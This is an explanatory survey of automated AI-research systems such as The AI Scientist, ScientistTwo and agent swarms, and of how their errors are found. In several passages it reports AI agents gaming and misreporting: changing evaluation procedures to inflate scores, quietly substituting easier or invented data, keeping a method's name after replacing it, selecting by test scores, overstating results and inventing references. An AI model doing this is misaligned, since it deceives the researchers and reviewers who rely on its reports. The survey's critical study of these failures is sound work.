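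## The AI Scientist: from templates to open-ended research, and the errors a finished paper hides

Machine-learning research needs no simulator, because its experiments are computer programs. An agent can write a training program, run it and measure the outcome without laboratory equipment. The field has therefore become the main testing ground for systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. The best-known series is from Sakana AI, and its three versions divide the work differently between people and the system.

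### Three versions of one system

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes the first two versions of The AI Scientist. The 2024 version starts from a code template that reproduces a standard training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. It proposes variations on that run, scores its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops any that closely resemble published work. It then runs up to five experiments by editing the template, keeps notes, and fills in a blank conference paper section by section. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, grades the paper.

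The template set the topic and the dataset, and gave the system working code to start from.

Version 2, from 2025, writes its own starting code. Since first attempts often crash, it searches a tree of experiments, where each branch either repairs a broken program or refines a working one. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising program as the starting point for the next.

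The third version, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026), hands the work to general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In each cycle, one agent writes a testable hypothesis, a plan and a *rubric* (a checklist that the implementation must satisfy). This agent can't run experiments. A second agent writes and tests the code. Several pairs can work in parallel and share their conclusions. Other agents then run ablations on the winning program, write the paper, and check its claims against the data.

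| Version | What people fix | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | Working code for one topic; a linear order of steps | Variations on the code, experiments, text |
| Version 2 (2025) | A broad theme; four stages and their stopping rules | The question, all code, experiments, text |
| The Agentic Scientist (2026) | Usually a starting program, the scoring code and a budget; the order of phases | Hypotheses, rubrics, changes to the code, ablations, text |

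The newest version has more freedom in its methods, but the rules for judging them are stricter. Unlike version 2, it needs an exact evaluator before it starts. Its agents can draft one for a simple task but may fail on larger ones, and Lange and colleagues prepared their five main test tasks by hand.

### How good are the papers?

The best-known evidence comes from a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by version 2. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if Lu and colleagues had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

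The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three typical papers would be accepted 97 percent of the time, so one acceptance out of three doesn't suggest above-average work. The workshop was also looking for negative results, which the accepted paper reported. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

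People had also chosen the three papers. Lu and colleagues kept the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented it correctly and that the formatting was right. Trehan and Chopra (2026) report in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that Lu's team picked three of 40 ideas. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find them among the rest.

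For larger comparisons, Lu and colleagues rely on the Automated Reviewer, which combines five machine-written reviews into one decision. They tested it on real conference submissions using *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates:

$$\frac{\text{share of accepted papers it accepts} + \text{share of rejected papers it rejects}}{2}$$

The Automated Reviewer scored 66 percent on papers from 2025, which couldn't have been in its language model's training data. Human reviewers also scored 66 percent in an earlier experiment at another conference, NeurIPS. The Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52 percent of the bad papers and wrongly rejected 17 percent of the good ones, while the human reviewers' rates were the reverse. Because the Automated Reviewer is so lenient, its approval of any single paper is weak evidence that the paper is good. It may still rank versions of a system correctly,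 and it gives higher scores to papers from newer models and longer searches.

The Agentic Scientist has one paper that passed outside review, at the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026, but people did much more of the work. They wrote the first rubrics and chose the topic, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. Before submission they added text amounting to 17.5 percent of the draft and deleted 10.7 percent. They removed citations that didn't support the claims attached to them, and where the draft said the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, they wrote that it performs on par.

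Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on orchestration, the code that coordinates the agents, as well as on the model. Their ablations support this only in part, because orchestration saved time without clearly producing better programs. When the system was set to improve a training program for a mathematical language model, two parallel workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four gave no further benefit. Progress was slower when the workers couldn't share what they had learned, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant over three runs. None of these runs removed the scaffold altogether, as in the comparison where simple baselines did so well against program-search systems.

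More seriously, in two of three runs with Kimi K3 in the same experiments, the agent changed how its trained model was tested. The original procedure scored one answer per question, and the new one generated several and used the most common. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right about 68 percent of the time, with no improvement in training. The instructions were to improve the training, but they didn't require the test to stay the same. Neither the evaluator nor the rubrics detected the change, which Lange and colleagues found when they audited the programs by hand.

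### Four errors under controlled conditions

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked systematically for errors of this kind in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that turns a research idea into a paper. The figures below are from the 2025 preprint; a later version appeared in *PNAS* in 2026.

To rule out recall, Luo and colleagues invented a task. The data are sequences of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red" determines which sequences count as correct. The system has to train a program to tell correct sequences from incorrect ones. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, they could present the system with one possible shortcut at a time.

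*Choice of benchmark.* Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to hard and had random five-letter names. It was also given the best score so far on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. A biased researcher would choose the easy ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever the order, in 82.4 percent of the 945 runs that made a choice. Someone choosing at random would do so once in 4,845 tries on average. The AI Scientist favoured easy data. When the earlier scores were visible, 47.1 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0 percent when the scores were hidden.

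*Data leakage* occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Luo and colleagues gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples the wrong label. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on those examples, so it shouldn't score much above 80 or 70 percent. A higher score suggests that test labels leaked into its training.

Each system made 20 attempts. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one point, and The AI Scientist exceeded it five times, with three perfect scores. The systems had used only part of the data or made up new data, and neither had looked at the test labels. Agent Laboratory invented one dataset to speed up training, according to its logs. The finished papers often didn't mention the substitution, so a reader would mistake a score of 100 percent on an easier, invented test for a result on the original one.

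*Misuse of metrics.* For this test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each sequence by the number of different shapes in it, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Suppose three sequences contain 4, 2 and 1 different shapes and a program gets only the first wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 2/3, but its shape-weighted accuracy is $(2+1)/(4+2+1) \approx 0.43$. By mislabelling sequences with many shapes or many colours, the researchers could lower either score, then check whether the system reported only the higher one.

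They found no clear sign of that. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it used neither and substituted something else, such as its training loss. These choices aren't dishonest, but they leave the reader with a number chosen for no good reason.

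*Bias towards positive results.* This term comes from the workshop abstract of *The More You Automate, the Less You See*; the preprint calls it post-hoc selection bias. Both systems try many experiments and use a language model to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this selector five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Validation data are examples set aside for choosing between methods, so that the test data stay untouched until the end. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A selector that ignores test scores would choose as before.

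| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors, especially The AI Scientist's, clearly used the test scores. The reversed results are artificial, and a careful person who saw such a conflict would investigate before choosing. But selecting by test score can mislead in ordinary cases too. As with the scaffolds evolved on AIME questions, the highest of many test scores is partly luck, so the paper may report an improvement that doesn't exist.

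### What the logs and code add

Even a careful reader would have trouble finding these errors from the paper alone. The paper names the four datasets the system used but not the 16 it passed over. It gives a test score, but only the code shows that the system replaced the test data. It reports one successful method and omits the others the system tried, so the reader can't adjust for the chance that one of them would succeed by luck.

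Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the logs and code helps in detecting the four errors. For each error, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it, and inserted the rarer errors by hand. They then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the faulty projects. Its accuracy was 51 percent, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74 percent when it also saw the logs and code. Accuracy on data leakage improved the most, from 45.5 to 80 percent, because the mistake is usually visible in the code that loads the data.

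They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The case for this is strong, but the detector is only good enough for a first screening. Even with full access, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given error, more than three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. It also can't find an error that left no trace in the logs.

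The experiments cover two systems running on models that are now old, so the rates may not apply to current systems. The Agentic Scientist, for instance, checks that its final evaluation data are separate from the data used in the search.

### Six ways to fail before the paper exists

Luo and colleagues set traps, whereas Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, recorded what went wrong in ordinary use. In 2025 they took four machine-generated ideas through a pipeline of six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code doing the programming. Three of the attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. They describe six kinds of failure:

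- *Defaults from training data.* The agent kept reinstalling an abandoned version of a software library for the card game Hanabi, even after they told it to use another.
- *Implementation drift.* When a difficult method ran into trouble, the agent replaced it with an easier one. One project was supposed to test a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. The training had completed less than 1 percent of its steps after an hour, so the agent switched to a standard technique and kept the original name.
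- *Loss of context.* In long projects the agent forgot earlier decisions and made up new settings, so that experiments were no longer comparable.
- *Overexcitement.* An agent reported that a hypothesis was "successfully validated" when the error was zero only because the program had been learning from a dummy signal.
- *Missing domain knowledge.* The system went on to test a hypothesis although its baseline performed 95 percent below the established level, which made any comparison meaningless.
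- *Poor scientific taste.* The planner project compared two methods on a game so easy that neither ever failed, and ran the test only once.

Four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra didn't measure which of their remedies worked. But their examples add to Luo and colleagues' finding by showing that a summary can mislead another agent inside the system, just as a paper can mislead an outside reader. The agent that evaluated the experiments relied on the coding agent's summary reports instead of the raw logs, so it missed failures that the logs showed. When an evaluating agent did compare the planner project with its original idea, it noticed that the name no longer fitted the method.

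### ScientistTwo and its reviewers

Google researchers reported much better papers in September 2026. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system the problems and code of 107 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and asked it to improve on each. The system lists the weaknesses of the human method, tests ideas on a small part of the data and then on all of it, runs ablations and writes a paper. An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, other agents run the extra experiments it asks for, and the cycle repeats.

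ScientistTwo beat the human method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, because a few very large gains pull up the average. One project took about two and a half days and cost roughly $3,800. The system didn't have to choose a field, benchmark or baseline, because the human paper supplied them.

Nam and colleagues compared the papers using ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in ScientistTwo's development. Ratings run from 1 to 10:

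| Source of the problems | ScholarPeer: human papers | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo | Stanford: human papers | Stanford: ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026, highlighted papers | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

ScholarPeer rates ScientistTwo higher in every comparison, but ScientistTwo had revised its papers until ScholarPeer rated them well. For the ICML papers, the first round of revision raised ScholarPeer's average rating from 5.2 to 6.9 and the Stanford reviewer's from 5.6 to 5.8. The Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate also rose, from 49 to 73.5 percent, so the first round probably made the papers better. The second round raised ScholarPeer's rating again, to 7.6, but the Stanford rating fell to 5.7, so that round mostly tailored the papers to ScholarPeer.

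On the Stanford ratings, ScientistTwo's papers score slightly above the ordinary accepted papers and below the highlighted ones. These averages leave out the 21 problems on which it failed to produce a paper. Over all 107 problems, the Stanford reviewer accepted 94 of the human papers and 62 of ScientistTwo's. That is far better than earlier systems, including version 2 of The AI Scientist, which had no papers accepted. These results don't show that ScientistTwo does better research than the people whose papers it started from.

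Nine experienced human reviewers also compared 33 of the papers with human ones. They rated the two sets equal overall, but preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks and very slightly preferred the methods in the human papers. This is better evidence than the automated scores, though it comes from a small group of reviewers and again covers only successful projects.

An automated reviewer's rating can show that a paper resembles those that conferences accept, and it is an easy way to compare drafts. But a reviewer that sees only the paper can't establish that the result is true, so Nam and colleagues also audited the code. Rerunning it reproduced the claimed scores in all 49 ICML papers. Before a final correction step, 11 of the papers described methods that didn't match their code, and the papers contained 19 invented references. The audit found no such errors after that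 step.

A reproducible score can still come from lucky selection, because rerunning the same code gives the same score. ScientistTwo keeps ideas that beat the human result on the full benchmark, then refines the best of them further. If those comparisons use the test data, its gains include some of the bias that Luo and colleagues measured. Testing the finished methods on new data would show how large that bias is.

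### Would a specialist pipeline have prevented the errors?

In a specialist pipeline, people would fix the datasets, measure, software and method in advance. The agent, if there was one, would fill in the rest.

| Error | Would a specialist pipeline prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy or first-listed datasets | Yes, though its designers could favour easy data themselves |
| Replacing or shrinking the data | Yes, if the agent can't edit the code that loads them |
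| Switching measures | Yes |
| Selecting on test scores | Only if the designers hide those scores |
| Outdated software | Yes, as long as someone maintains it |
| Drifting to an easier method | Yes, because the method is fixed |
| Losing track of settings | Yes, because they are stored in one place |
| Overstating results | Partly, since people would write the claims |
| Missing domain knowledge | Yes, for the problems its designers had in mind |
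| Poor experimental design | Only for those same problems |

Selection on test scores is the most important exception because the agents didn't introduce it. The people who designed both systems gave the selector access to the test results. Wang and colleagues made a similar choice by hand when they reported whichever of 15 image-processing programs scored best on the test images. A fixed pipeline repeats its designers' mistakes on every run, but a mistake in one known place is easier to find and fix.

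A pipeline with a fixed method can't drift to an easier one, but it also can't try a new one, and all of Lossfunk's failed projects were attempts to do something new. The most promising compromise is to leave the ideas and the code to the agent and keep the data, the measure and the final test out of its reach, as EurekAgent does with its scoring code. This would have stopped the agent that switched to majority voting, but it wouldn't have helped Lossfunk's planner project, where the game was so easy that the evaluator would have correctly given both methods a perfect score.

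## A society of 936 agents: what automation changes in scientific practice

The AI Scientist and ScientistTwo wrote papers for people and other programs to assess. In a much larger experiment in the second half of 2026, agents also read, cited and reviewed one another's work. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published the results in November as *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026) concludes from these results, in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, that agents check findings reliably when they can run the code, but have few new ideas.

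### How the society worked

For twelve weeks from mid-August, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The experiment began in one laboratory and expanded to five, then 35. Human operators supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents posted 936 studies to a shared preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they opened themselves. The studies ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew science magazine *Hayadan*. Most of the experiments used openly available language models of at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

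A ledger linked 1.92 million numbers in the papers to the output files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from these files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence against invented or miscopied numbers, but it can't reveal a faulty experiment. In one study, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, and numbers from such a study would still match their output files.

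Some of the agents' habits were better than those of many human researchers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own findings before the papers came out. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of the original claim. Only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis held up. Once negative and positive results earned the same credit, other agents cited both equally often.

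### Checking with and without the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. By the balanced accuracy that Lu and colleagues used for their Automated Reviewer, this is

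$$\frac{11/16 + 6/16}{2} \approx 53\%$$

and guessing gives 50. The agent editor put the problem well: text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

Reading the code proved valuable when the referees ran out of credit. The editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One submission contained the script that overwrote failures, another looked up the answer key, and the third gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant.

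A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the paper's data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only reviews were therefore useful as a list of things to test but poor as verdicts, since about half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion.

Running code didn't help the agents interpret their results. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A comparison based on three runs can easily miss a real improvement of two percentage points, so a null result may mean only that the experiment was too small. Agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

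### Few new ideas

In a blind comparison, two Gemini models scored 202 of the studies against human preprints from the same months. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.08 points higher on how well their claims matched their evidence and 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour. The human preprints scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 points higher on significance.

The agents' overall lead in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This makes the lead weaker evidence about agents in general, since much of it may be due to the pipeline.

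The novelty scores are weak evidence too, because the raters saw only text. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged machine-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists.

A comparison of what the papers contain is more informative. The agents' most popular subject was *continual learning*, which is training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these studies with 166 papers on the same subject from leading conferences:

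| | Human conference papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built, then stopped. Part of the gap between these studies and conference papers comes from selection, because conferences favour new methods that beat a baseline and the agent studies were not filtered this way. Counting new concepts in ordinary human preprints would show how much selection contributes. The agents also seldom built on one another's work, and their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce.

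### A swarm with only a topic

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University provided even less direction, with no scientific ideas and no score. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents, mostly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and access to software. They prompted the agents to make correct, original and useful progress and not to stop. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

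Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 over four weeks at pay-per-use prices. Most of the results are modest, such as replacing a general bound with a sharp one, though some drafts claim to disprove published conjectures.

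Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They don't say how large that part is, and they haven't yet compared the machine-checked proofs with the claims in the drafts. The agents caught some serious errors themselves. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. A later agent audit found that the certificate checker had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds remained certified. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203.

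The two researchers had spent the first part of 2026 building research tools with more structure and closer supervision, but those tools never got far enough to judge. They conclude that the structure mostly hindered the work. This is weak evidence for generalist agents over specialist ones, because the models also improved in the meantime and nobody ran the old tools on the new models.

Reviewing the output is now the slow part. One person spending three working days on each of the 53 papers and programmes would need 159 working days, or more than seven months. Three days is short for checking a long theoretical paper, so this estimate is probably low.

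An earlier project shows how few results can survive a full review. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (January 2026), Feng and colleagues screened 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct, but only 13 of those were also meaningful. (A correct solution can be pointless if, for example, it exploits a loophole in the problem's wording.) According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five of the 13 appeared to be new, and the other eight were existing solutions that the system had found in the literature.

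So experts had to judge 40 candidates for each new result. The survey also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because it mixes solving problems with searching for existing solutions, and some of the "open" problems weren't open. The models of late 2026 are much better at mathematics, so the share of wrong solutions has probably fallen. But even a proof checker wouldn't have removed the pointless solutions or the rediscoveries, since both can be valid proofs.

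### The shortage of validation capacity

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, divides research into having ideas, searching for the best candidate and validating it. Agents have made the first two much easier. Validation still needs laboratories, materials and time, and even in a fully automated laboratory, researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

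The essay's examples depend on such tests. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and Google's AI co-scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked and two of the agent's did. This is promising, but if the two successes had been distributed at random among the five drugs, both would have been among the agent's picks 30 percent of the time. Only the cell tests could separate the good candidates from the others, and a fair comparison between Peltz and the agent would need many more such tests.

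Some arithmetic shows why cheap ideas put pressure on testing. Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. A laboratory test detects 90 percent of the true ones and wrongly passes 5 percent of the false ones. It yields 45 true positives and $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$ false ones, so slightly more than half of the "discoveries" are wrong. In general, if a share $p$ of the hypotheses is true, the test detects a share $s$ of those and it wrongly passes a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of positive results that are true is

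$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

If only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, the same test gives 9 true positives and about 50 false ones, and the share of positives that are true drops from 49 to 15 percent. Adding many weaker hypotheses therefore makes each positive result less trustworthy.

Repeating the test on the roughly 93 positives from the first example would leave about 40 true ones and 2 false ones. This requires few extra tests, but it works only if the errors are independent. A badly calibrated instrument, like the thermometers that all read two degrees high, would produce the same false positives both times.

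If a laboratory can still test only 1,000 hypotheses, generating more of them helps only if the agent can also tell which are the most promising. If it could raise the share of true hypotheses among those tested from 5 to 10 percent, the laboratory would get 90 true positives and 45 false positives from the same number of tests. For laboratory science, an agent's skill in ranking hypotheses may matter more than the number it can produce.

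In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Zitnik and colleagues explain why methods from mathematics are hard to apply to biomedicine. A program search like AlphaEvolve can score each candidate at almost no cost and learn from thousands of failures. A biomedical experiment is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question, so an agent has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. Zitnik and colleagues propose that AI keep reviewing its hypotheses as results come in and record which hypothesis is behind each result. Scientists would choose which experiments to run.

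A discovery from September shows the imbalance. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then did all the biochemical work. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 027* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that they had not yet determined what the system does.

Specialist tools also produce more results than scientists can validate. No laboratory could determine 200 million protein structures to check AlphaFold's predictions. But AlphaFold makes one kind of prediction and gives a confidence level for each part of it, so a blind test on a sample shows users when to trust the rest. A swarm's output may include a theorem, a simulation and a proposed experiment, which each need a different expert and a different check.

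### Choosing problems and defining scores

Many people predict that scientists will spend less time producing results and more time deciding what to work on. Alex Davies, who helps lead DeepMind's work on mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and choose the next questions. This change comes from generalist agents in particular, because a specialist tool works only on the problem it was built for.

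The evidence that people are still better at choosing what to study comes mostly from tests of ideas. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Evans found that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, for example that a suspected effect doesn't exist, while human scientists did so more freely.

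Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that choosing problems will remain a human strength. Their agents picked all their own problems within the given topic, though nobody has reviewed how well they chose. The two researchers think people may still deliberately keep this role, because whoever chooses the problems sets a field's direction.

Scientists already divide the work of forming research questions between themselves and AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. They often asked the model what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to assess or refine it.

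Defining the score is the other part of setting a task. This matters most for program searches, which can't start without a score, so it isn't specific to generalist agents. Samuel Rodriques, of the company Edison Scientific and the non-profit FutureHouse, has published twelve hard problems in biology, chosen so that a standard laboratory can check any answer against a measurable result within days or weeks. Finding such problems takes a biologist's knowledge of what a laboratory can measure. The time limit also excludes questions that take years to test, including many in medicine.

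A swarm with no score still needs a standard of success. Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs required a formal proof where possible, an independent computation for numerical results, and a review by a fresh agent in every case. People have to decide which checks are enough for each kind of result, which has much the same effect as writing an evaluator.

### Who validates the results

DeepMind wants governments to fund more laboratories, including automated ones, and journals to let referees use agents, starting with tasks such as finding errors. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) also supports developing AI scientists, provided institutions reorganise around verification and accountability. Seventeen scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* described what they would want to verify and keep under human control.

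Gusev and Bernal Neira agree that checking is now the scarce resource but don't think scientists should spend their careers reviewing machine output. They expect that people under pressure would approve results they hadn't read. They propose letting machines and agents check most results, while experts check a random sample and publish the error rate. If 5 percent of a swarm's accepted claims were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no error only about 5 percent of the time ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). Sixty careful checks without an error would be fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, however many claims there are. Experts would have to repeat the audit for each new model.

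Adding more agent reviewers is a poor substitute for such an audit. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes, because the judges made the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses an error 30 percent of the time, nine independent reviewers would almost never all miss it, but two would both miss it 9 percent of the time.

Human experts aren't fully independent of the agents either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners followed the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This shows that their judgement wasn't a separate check on the agent, but not that they would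 accept errors, since neither option was wrong.

Machine-checked proofs leave a smaller but similar task. In November, OpenAI published a theorem on how fast computers can multiply matrices. As Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036*, the theorem allows methods that use division, but the version checked in Lean covers only methods that don't. Somebody has to compare the two statements to notice the difference. Torres also describes a project by mathematicians to extract a readable proof from Alpöge's Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, because a proof can be certain without teaching anyone anything.

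### Training students

Research students have traditionally learned by doing a small, well-defined part of someone else's project. Generalist agents can now do many of those parts, which makes them a bigger threat to training than specialist tools. A specialist tool replaces one task and leaves the others for students to learn from.

Gusev and Bernal Neira worry most about how groups will spend their research budgets. A group that wants the most results for its money would employ one experienced researcher and spend the rest on computing. But experienced researchers start out as students, so if a whole field did this, it would eventually run out of experienced researchers. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore want institutions to fund training as a long-term investment. They also want students to be assessed on their understanding, because a finished paper no longer demonstrates it. They concede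 that cheaper research could increase the demand for researchers by making more questions worth asking.

DeepMind shares the concern and suggests periods of training without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. An education experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite gives this some support. Students with unrestricted access to a model did better on their exercises but worse once they lost it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but did no better afterwards than those who had never had a model. Research training lasts years and involves harder judgements, and Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no tested way to teach those judgements without the work that agents now do.

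### Assigning credit

Universities reward researchers largely for their papers, on the assumption that each paper takes months of skilled work. If a prompt and a subscription can produce 22 drafts in a few weeks, the number of papers is no longer a good measure of that work. Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to stop counting papers and to judge each result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and by how thoroughly it has been checked. They also propose publishing claims individually, each labeled to show whether a machine, an agent or a person has checked it.

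DeepMind puts more emphasis on recording who did what, through watermarks in machine-written text and short "Human-AI Interaction Cards" that list the important prompts and outputs. Gusev and Bernal Neira think nobody can enforce a rule requiring proof of human work, because anyone can rewrite machine-written text and a theorem has no particular wording to watermark. They add that researchers have a reason to hide their use of AI as long as admitting it makes others trust them less.

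Even with a complete record, credit may be hard to divide. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces the decisions in three experiments through full transcripts of what people and agents wrote. Between 59 and 68 percent of the error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. The division is clearer with a specialist tool, because the user chooses the problem and interprets the answer, whereas a generalist agent takes part in both.

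The first major credit dispute of this kind came in September. OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says an internal investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

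Scientists and companies haven't settled on how to credit AI. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication names no human authors. In the same week, Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a theory of quantum gravity and acknowledged that several calculations and proofs came from months of work with GPT-6 Astra, but did not list the model as an author.

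## Warnings about overreliance on automated discovery

A generalist agent can help choose the problem, analyse the data and write the paper, so its users have fewer chances to notice when something is wrong. The danger is *overreliance*, which means trusting or using automated results beyond what anyone has checked or understood. Three warnings, published in 2024, 2025 and 2026, contain arguments about this danger that are detailed enough to test.

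### Producing more and understanding less

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles:

| Role | What scientists hope for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Summaries of the literature and new hypotheses | Google's AI co-scientist |
| Surrogate | Data that would be slow or expensive to collect | Language models that answer in place of human participants |
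| Quant | Analysis of data too large or complex for people | The agent that analysed old collider data |
| Arbiter | Judgements of papers and proposals | The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer |

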